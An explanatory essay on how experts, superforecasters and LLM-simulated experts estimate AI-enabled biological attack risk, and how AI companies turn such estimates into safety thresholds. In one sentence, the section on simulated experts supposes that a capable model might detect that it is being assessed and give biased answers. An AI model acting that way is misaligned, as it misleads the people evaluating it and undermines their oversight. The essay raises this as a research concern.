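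People may also change their estimates more when they imagine a result than when they learn of one, as the later panel's answers suggest. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to suppose that 25% succeeded in a 2026 repeat, the median risk was 0.7%. The comparison is inexact because the imagined trial used newer models and had a lower success rate in the internet group.

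The panel also responded less to the real result than to the hypothetical one. In the hypothetical questions, a success rate of 5% instead of 25% cut the estimated risk by more than half, from 0.7% to 0.3%. When the forecasters learned that the real figure was 5%, not the 27% they had expected, their median fell by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The earlier survey asked thirteen questions that each changed a single fact, and this may have encouraged people to change their answers, because leaving an answer alone can feel like ignoring the question.

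Differences between the panels and an exaggerated response to hypothetical questions both seem plausible explanations, and the published medians are not enough to distinguish them. The most direct test would be to ask the original 68 participants for a new baseline. Until then, the 1.5% figure is better evidence of what experts in early 2025 thought the test result would mean than of what experts believe now.

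### Eliciting very small probabilities

Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.3% and 0.03%, so how a question is asked can strongly affect the answer. In the clearest case, members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk after the tournament organisers showed them examples of rare events. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

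Respondents to the second survey also gave odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage, so it is unclear whether the format or the examples affected their answers more. Someone who means "very unlikely" might write 1% on a percentage scale but "one in a million" when giving odds. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, and for experts, many of whom had already settled on a view.

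One remedy is to ask for the same probability in both formats and see whether the answers agree. Another is to test forecasters on hundreds of unrelated rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 such events a 1% chance, about three should happen. This would show whether the forecaster's 1% estimates are generally accurate, but not whether they understand epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute lists better methods for low-probability forecasts among its planned projects.

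**Anchoring.** Righetti's reviewers may have stayed close to the figures they had read, and this could happen in other studies too. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from an LLM. They told the experts that the probability without an LLM was 25%. For the LLMs of the time, the experts estimated 30% to 35%. The true effect may be small, but the experts may also have started from 25% and adjusted it only slightly.

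Experts do not always accept the numbers they are given. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities and the reasoning behind them, then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three replacements. But the test involved only one expert, in a field with many recorded attacks, and a biologist would have much less evidence to check a false figure against.

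Recent events can have a similar effect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate risks that are prominent or widely discussed. A well-publicised AI test result could lead to such an overestimate, although the later panel's estimate of 0.3% does not suggest that o3's score alarmed its members.

A panel's makeup depends on who accepts, who finishes and whose answers are kept, as well as on who is invited. For the malware study, Murray and Papadatos's team invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The team also excluded two experts' answers because they had misunderstood the questions. With so few people, losing one can noticeably change the result.

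*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that panels on biological risk include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity experts. The summary of the 2025 survey reports experts' fields of study and doctorates, but divides their expertise only into biosecurity, wet-lab biology or both. It therefore does not show whether people who study past weapons programmes, such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, would have given lower estimates.

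In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This is a good reason to use medians for ordinary questions, but calculating expected deaths still requires the mean.

The quartiles in Parry and colleagues' first survey imply that the mean was at least about 0.33%. About a quarter of the 77 forecasters gave at least 1%, another quarter gave between 0.3% and 1%, and another quarter gave between 0.005% and 0.3%. The mean could have been much higher, because a single answer of 50% would have contributed 0.65 percentage points.

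The geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, limits the influence of very high answers. For the earlier example of five forecasts from 0.005% to 10%, it is 0.27%, close to the median of 0.3%, while the ordinary mean is about 2.3%. But a single answer of zero makes it zero, and answers close to zero lower it sharply. Whichever average researchers use, they still have to decide how seriously to take the most extreme forecasters.

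### Whether forecasting skill carries over to rare catastrophes

The best evidence that superforecasters' skill applies to biology is the laboratory trial, where they made the most accurate forecasts even though many of the experts knew far more about the work. General forecasting skill also seems to be real, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in the tournament, roughly the difference between the 3rd and 50th percentiles.

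But this was a single trial, and it did not test rare events. The most accurate fifth of forecasters were somewhat less worried about an outbreak than the whole panel, though Parry and colleagues ranked people on only 12 questions and describe the top-fifth cut-off as arbitrary.

Accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions was unrelated to beliefs about catastrophe, which is the strongest evidence on the other side. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

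A person who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen can build an excellent forecasting record without being able to tell a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk. The same habit leads to errors when things change quickly, which may be why superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. It could still be the right habit for forecasting biological attacks, which have been very rare, unless AI is about to make past rates a poor predictor of future ones.

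Some critics doubt that better probabilities would help much, even if superforecasters could provide them. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) replies to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who study superforecasters. Drawing on experience in insurance and risk management, it argues that decision makers are usually poorly equipped to use probabilities, and asks for proof that more accurate ones bring benefits. Probabilities may also reveal little about the scale of the harm, most of which may come from a few extreme events. A forecaster could know the exact chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths and still not know whether it would kill 200,000 people or 200 million.

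Long discussion did little to settle a similar disagreement about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Those answers could at least show who was closer on the intermediate steps.

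More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. In one, both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then. This question is closer to the subject than hydrogen prices, but natural outbreaks will probably decide the result, so it will be of little use in judging forecasts of deliberate ones.

### Structured panels

Many risk researchers try to reduce these problems with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and then revise their own. Murray and Barrett's team uses a variant called IDEA. Experts make individual estimates, discuss them as a group and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second estimates. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking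 for the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence.

The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they do not have to agree. Some misunderstandings can still remain. In the malware study, the organisers confirmed only after the workshop that two experts had misread the question.

Murray and Barrett's team also gives experts practice in estimating probabilities and has superforecasters question their reasoning. This seems a better use of the two groups than asking which to trust, because a virologist can supply the facts and a superforecaster can notice when a 5% estimate is poorly supported. However, a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

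Splitting a question into steps, as Righetti does, makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it does not guarantee a more accurate overall estimate. If all five quantities in Righetti's formula were twice their true value, the result would be 32 times the true value. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the same step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

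In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system would not enable serious cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to be true. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

That calculation treats the components as independent, which is often unrealistic. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current models leave out these possible correlations. An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others, so a model that treats these abilities as independent may underestimate the chance that AI helps with every stage.

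### Simulated experts

Because suitable experts are scarce, some researchers have tried replacing them with LLMs. Murray and Barrett's team used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and approaches. Playing each specialist in turn, an LLM analysed a task that a hypothetical AI system could solve and estimated how much such a system would help an attacker. The researchers averaged the five estimates.

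The simulated experts passed several basic tests. They could judge which tasks were harder, and their estimates changed sensibly when the researchers described a more skilled attacker or a better-defended target. Their estimates also closely followed those of one group of human experts, but not those of a second. At least one of the human groups must have been wrong, so agreement with people is a weak measure of accuracy.

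In a model of ransomware attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that probabilities from LLM-simulated experts were within 6% of human experts' on average, and always within 15%. But the simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, and their answers did not always imply a higher risk when the AI system could solve harder tasks. Because one LLM plays all five roles, the opinions are not independent, and averaging them cannot remove a bias they share.

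Other studies give mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which LLMs were nearly as accurate as human crowds on ordinary forecasting questions. It also cites a study in which LLMs' ratings of future scenarios were only moderately correlated with people's and tended to be too positive.

Most of this risk research concerns cyberattacks, where both people and LLMs can draw on decades of recorded incidents. An LLM estimate within 6% of a human estimate is useful when the human estimate is 30%, but it is little evidence that an LLM could estimate how many people in a million would try to start an epidemic. Human experts' estimates of that number differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

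Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because an LLM would be assessing the danger of systems much like itself. A more capable model might detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. The 0.3% and 1.5% estimates have also been public since July 2025, so a newer LLM that gives similar figures may only be repeating them.

Simulated experts could still help researchers study how the form of a question affects the answer. Researchers could tell one copy of an LLM that AI had matched the virologists, ask another to imagine that it had, and compare the two estimates. With people, this would require two large groups of experts who had not already heard the result.

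## From a probability to a company's safety threshold

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, long before anyone knows which forecasts were right. Large developers have written policies for these decisions. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most of the policies rely on capability thresholds. Under a capability threshold, a company must add safeguards once its model can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead sets how much harm is tolerable, given both its likelihood and its severity.

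Regulators in older industries often use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. UK nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million.

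A company that uses only capability thresholds still has to decide where to set them. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company first choose a tolerable level of risk, then model how AI could lead to harm, and finally work out which capability would push the risk over the limit.

Suppose a company decides that its AI model must not raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points. In Righetti's model of attacks by one to five people, each additional 1% of science graduates who could make a virus raises that chance by about 0.03 points, if nothing else changes. The company should therefore set its capability threshold at an AI model that enables about another 3% of graduates to make one. But if only one graduate in a billion would try each year, the rate suggested in an appendix to Righetti's report, the risk would reach the company's limit only if AI enabled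 about another 96% of graduates. The same limit could therefore require strict safeguards soon or none at all, depending on how many graduates would try.

Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model and society may have other defences.

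### Deaths and dollars

Righetti estimates that if AI became a capable coach for laboratory work and planning, expected deaths from these attacks would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. To express the increase in money, Righetti uses a value of $8.75 million per life from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency:

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year.

Such values come from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Righetti applies the US figure to deaths worldwide, and using lower values for poorer countries would reduce the total. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year, an increase valued at about $440 billion.

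These totals leave out lost output, illness and missed schooling. Anthropic quotes an estimate that COVID-19 would reduce world output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Righetti's coaching scenario raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points. If such an epidemic cost as much as COVID-19, that increase would add about $124 billion a year in expected economic losses. However, the average epidemic in Righetti's model kills far fewer people than COVID-19 did.

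### Whether an expected loss counts as severe harm

Righetti concludes that the coaching scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. An extra 12,000 deaths would meet the first criterion. The $105 billion is a doubtful fit for the second, because it is only just over one hundred billion and is a monetary value placed on the same deaths, not a measure of economic damage.

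A bigger difficulty is that the definition describes harm that actually occurs, whereas 12,000 is an average over possible outcomes. Each year in Righetti's scenario has about a 99% chance of no such epidemic and a 1% chance of one that might kill millions.

Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people, so all of them meet OpenAI's definition, including those that AI did not contribute to. The definition therefore cannot be used to determine whether AI has made the risk unacceptable. It also does not specify a period over which to average the harm. The same increase in risk amounts to 12,000 deaths a year, 1,000 a month or 33 a day, and only the first two figures are in the thousands. OpenAI says it also considers how likely severe harm is, but the definition contains no probability. Comparing an expected loss with the definition therefore requires choosing a period and a tolerable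 likelihood.

The UK's National Risk Register avoids part of this problem by plotting likelihood and impact on separate axes. Righetti places the epidemic risk on an adapted version of its chart, where the coaching scenario moves it into a more concerning category because its likelihood rises sevenfold while the size of the epidemic stays the same. Righetti calls the plot "stylised", and the comparison is loose because the register covers risks to the UK and Righetti's model covers the world.

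The risk looks different when compared with the UK nuclear limits. Spread over about eight billion people, 2,000 expected deaths a year is a risk of roughly one in four million per person, and 14,000 is about one in 600,000. AI would move the risk from just inside the broadly acceptable region to just outside it, still far below the unacceptable level. But those limits apply to a single plant, and an average risk per person is the same whether people die one at a time or all at once. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators more often set several limits on fatalities, each pairing a death toll with a likelihood.

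### How the choice of estimate changes the decision

Righetti's estimates of 2,000 deaths at baseline and 14,000 with AI are medians, with 90% ranges of 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000. The means are higher because a few simulated runs combine a high chance of attack with a very deadly epidemic. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the means are about 8,000 and 58,000.

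The table compares these figures with those of Righetti's eleven reviewers.

| Estimate | Expected deaths a year, now | With AI coaching | Value of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers' median | 5,000 | 7,000 | $18 billion |
| All reviewers' median | 2,000 | 8,000 | $53 billion |
| Righetti's median | 2,000 | 14,000 | $105 billion |
| Righetti's mean (approximate) | 8,000 | 58,000 | $440 billion |
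| Top of Righetti's 90% range | 35,000 | 305,000 | $2.4 trillion |

A company that would tolerate up to 10,000 additional expected deaths a year could release the model if it used the reviewers' medians, but not if it used Righetti's. If the company took "hundreds of billions" to mean at least $200 billion, only the last two rows would qualify. The experts' figures are particularly uncertain. Their median probability of an epidemic tripled, yet their median estimate of deaths rose by only 40%.

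Expected deaths are usually calculated from the mean number of deaths per epidemic, which depends heavily on the rarest epidemics. Righetti compared several estimates of this mean, most of them between one million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A company's estimate of expected deaths could therefore change severalfold depending on its assumptions about very rare epidemics.

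A cautious company might prefer the top of the range. It would then have to apply its limit to the increase caused by AI, because the top of the baseline range, 35,000 deaths, is already higher than Righetti's median for the AI scenario.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, which included its biological classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model needed these safeguards. Its policy required stronger protection unless it could show that a model was far enough below the capability threshold, and it could no longer show that for Claude Opus 4.

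In the trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which was part of the evidence, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic had set its threshold for this test at 2.8 times the internet group's score, and the result was 2.5 times. With a margin of 13 percentage points either way, the score could have been above the 70% needed to reach the threshold. Every participant's plan also contained a critical failure. If Anthropic had followed the average result alone, it would have kept the weaker safeguards, so its decision was more cautious than its test threshold required.

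OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later. Its framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and requires safeguards before such a model is released. In June 2025, executives said they expected upcoming models to reach that level (Fortune, 2025). In July, OpenAI applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

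Several other developers have also added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices, according to a 2026 safety report cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks, when it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the level above High.

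A company that applies safeguards when it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold must still decide how much doubt is enough. A 5% chance might justify expensive safeguards if crossing the threshold would lead to 50,000 deaths a year, but not if it would lead to five. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 update, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards themselves. It also suggests that people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything worse happened. That is less reassuring for epidemics, since the first successful release could cause a large outbreak.

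No company appears to have justified a biological threshold with a probability from these studies. Anthropic came closest in its February 2026 risk report, which cites Righetti's work to support the claim that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack. But the report repeats none of the figures and describes the contribution of Anthropic's own models to the risk as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had said that its risk reports would "quantify risk", but this rating has no number attached, so readers cannot tell whether "very low" means 0.01% a year or 1%.

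Anthropic says its test results are hard to translate into real-world risk because it does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and it has to test models on substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It still argues that even a modest increase in the chance of an attack deserves high priority because so many people could die.

### The policies in late 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These people resemble the science graduates in Righetti's model.

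The other threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead. In autumn 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Fable 5.1 had not reached this threshold, and released the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous one.

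*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which GovAI published, as it did Righetti's report, describes how the policy has changed. Early versions specified the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each capability level, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be needed, and that stopping while others continue might leave less careful companies in the lead.

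For known weapons, the industry recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This is in effect a risk threshold, but it has no number for what counts as significant. Righetti's estimated rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year is significant as a sevenfold increase, but someone could also describe it as an increase of less than one percentage point.

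OpenAI continued to use its Preparedness Framework in 2026. It also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adds a formal decision about whether a model's risk is acceptable.

Whatever threshold a company sets, its safeguards have to work as planned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover a large set of conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The experts who forecast that safeguards would remove most of the added risk may not have allowed for such mistakes.

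### How much weight the estimates should carry

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds directly address harm, which is what the public cares about, while a capability threshold may restrict something harmless. Measuring risk in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company compare biological risks with cyberattacks and spend its safety budget where it helps most. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk a profitable model presents once it is ready.

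Righetti adds that quantifying the risk can prevent overreaction as well as complacency. Tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would justify action, but governments must weigh them against natural pandemics and other health problems. Righetti compares targeted safeguards to compulsory seat belts, which made driving safer without a ban on cars.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. They want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those, because tests of what a model can do are more reliable than estimates of the harm it might cause. Risk estimates could play a larger part if they improved. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using unverifiable forecasts in public policy, which supports at least this much caution, though they object less to companies using them.

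*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends risk thresholds specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed them. That standard would be hard to meet with current estimates. Righetti's reviewers all read the same draft, and some still gave ranges that did not overlap.

A strict numerical limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. There is so little evidence on how many people would attempt an attack that a company could bring almost any model under the limit by assuming a lower attempt rate, and outsiders would struggle to prove the assumption wrong. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is tolerable, because the public bears most of it. Anthropic likewise says that third parties should judge whether developers'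 safety arguments are good enough.
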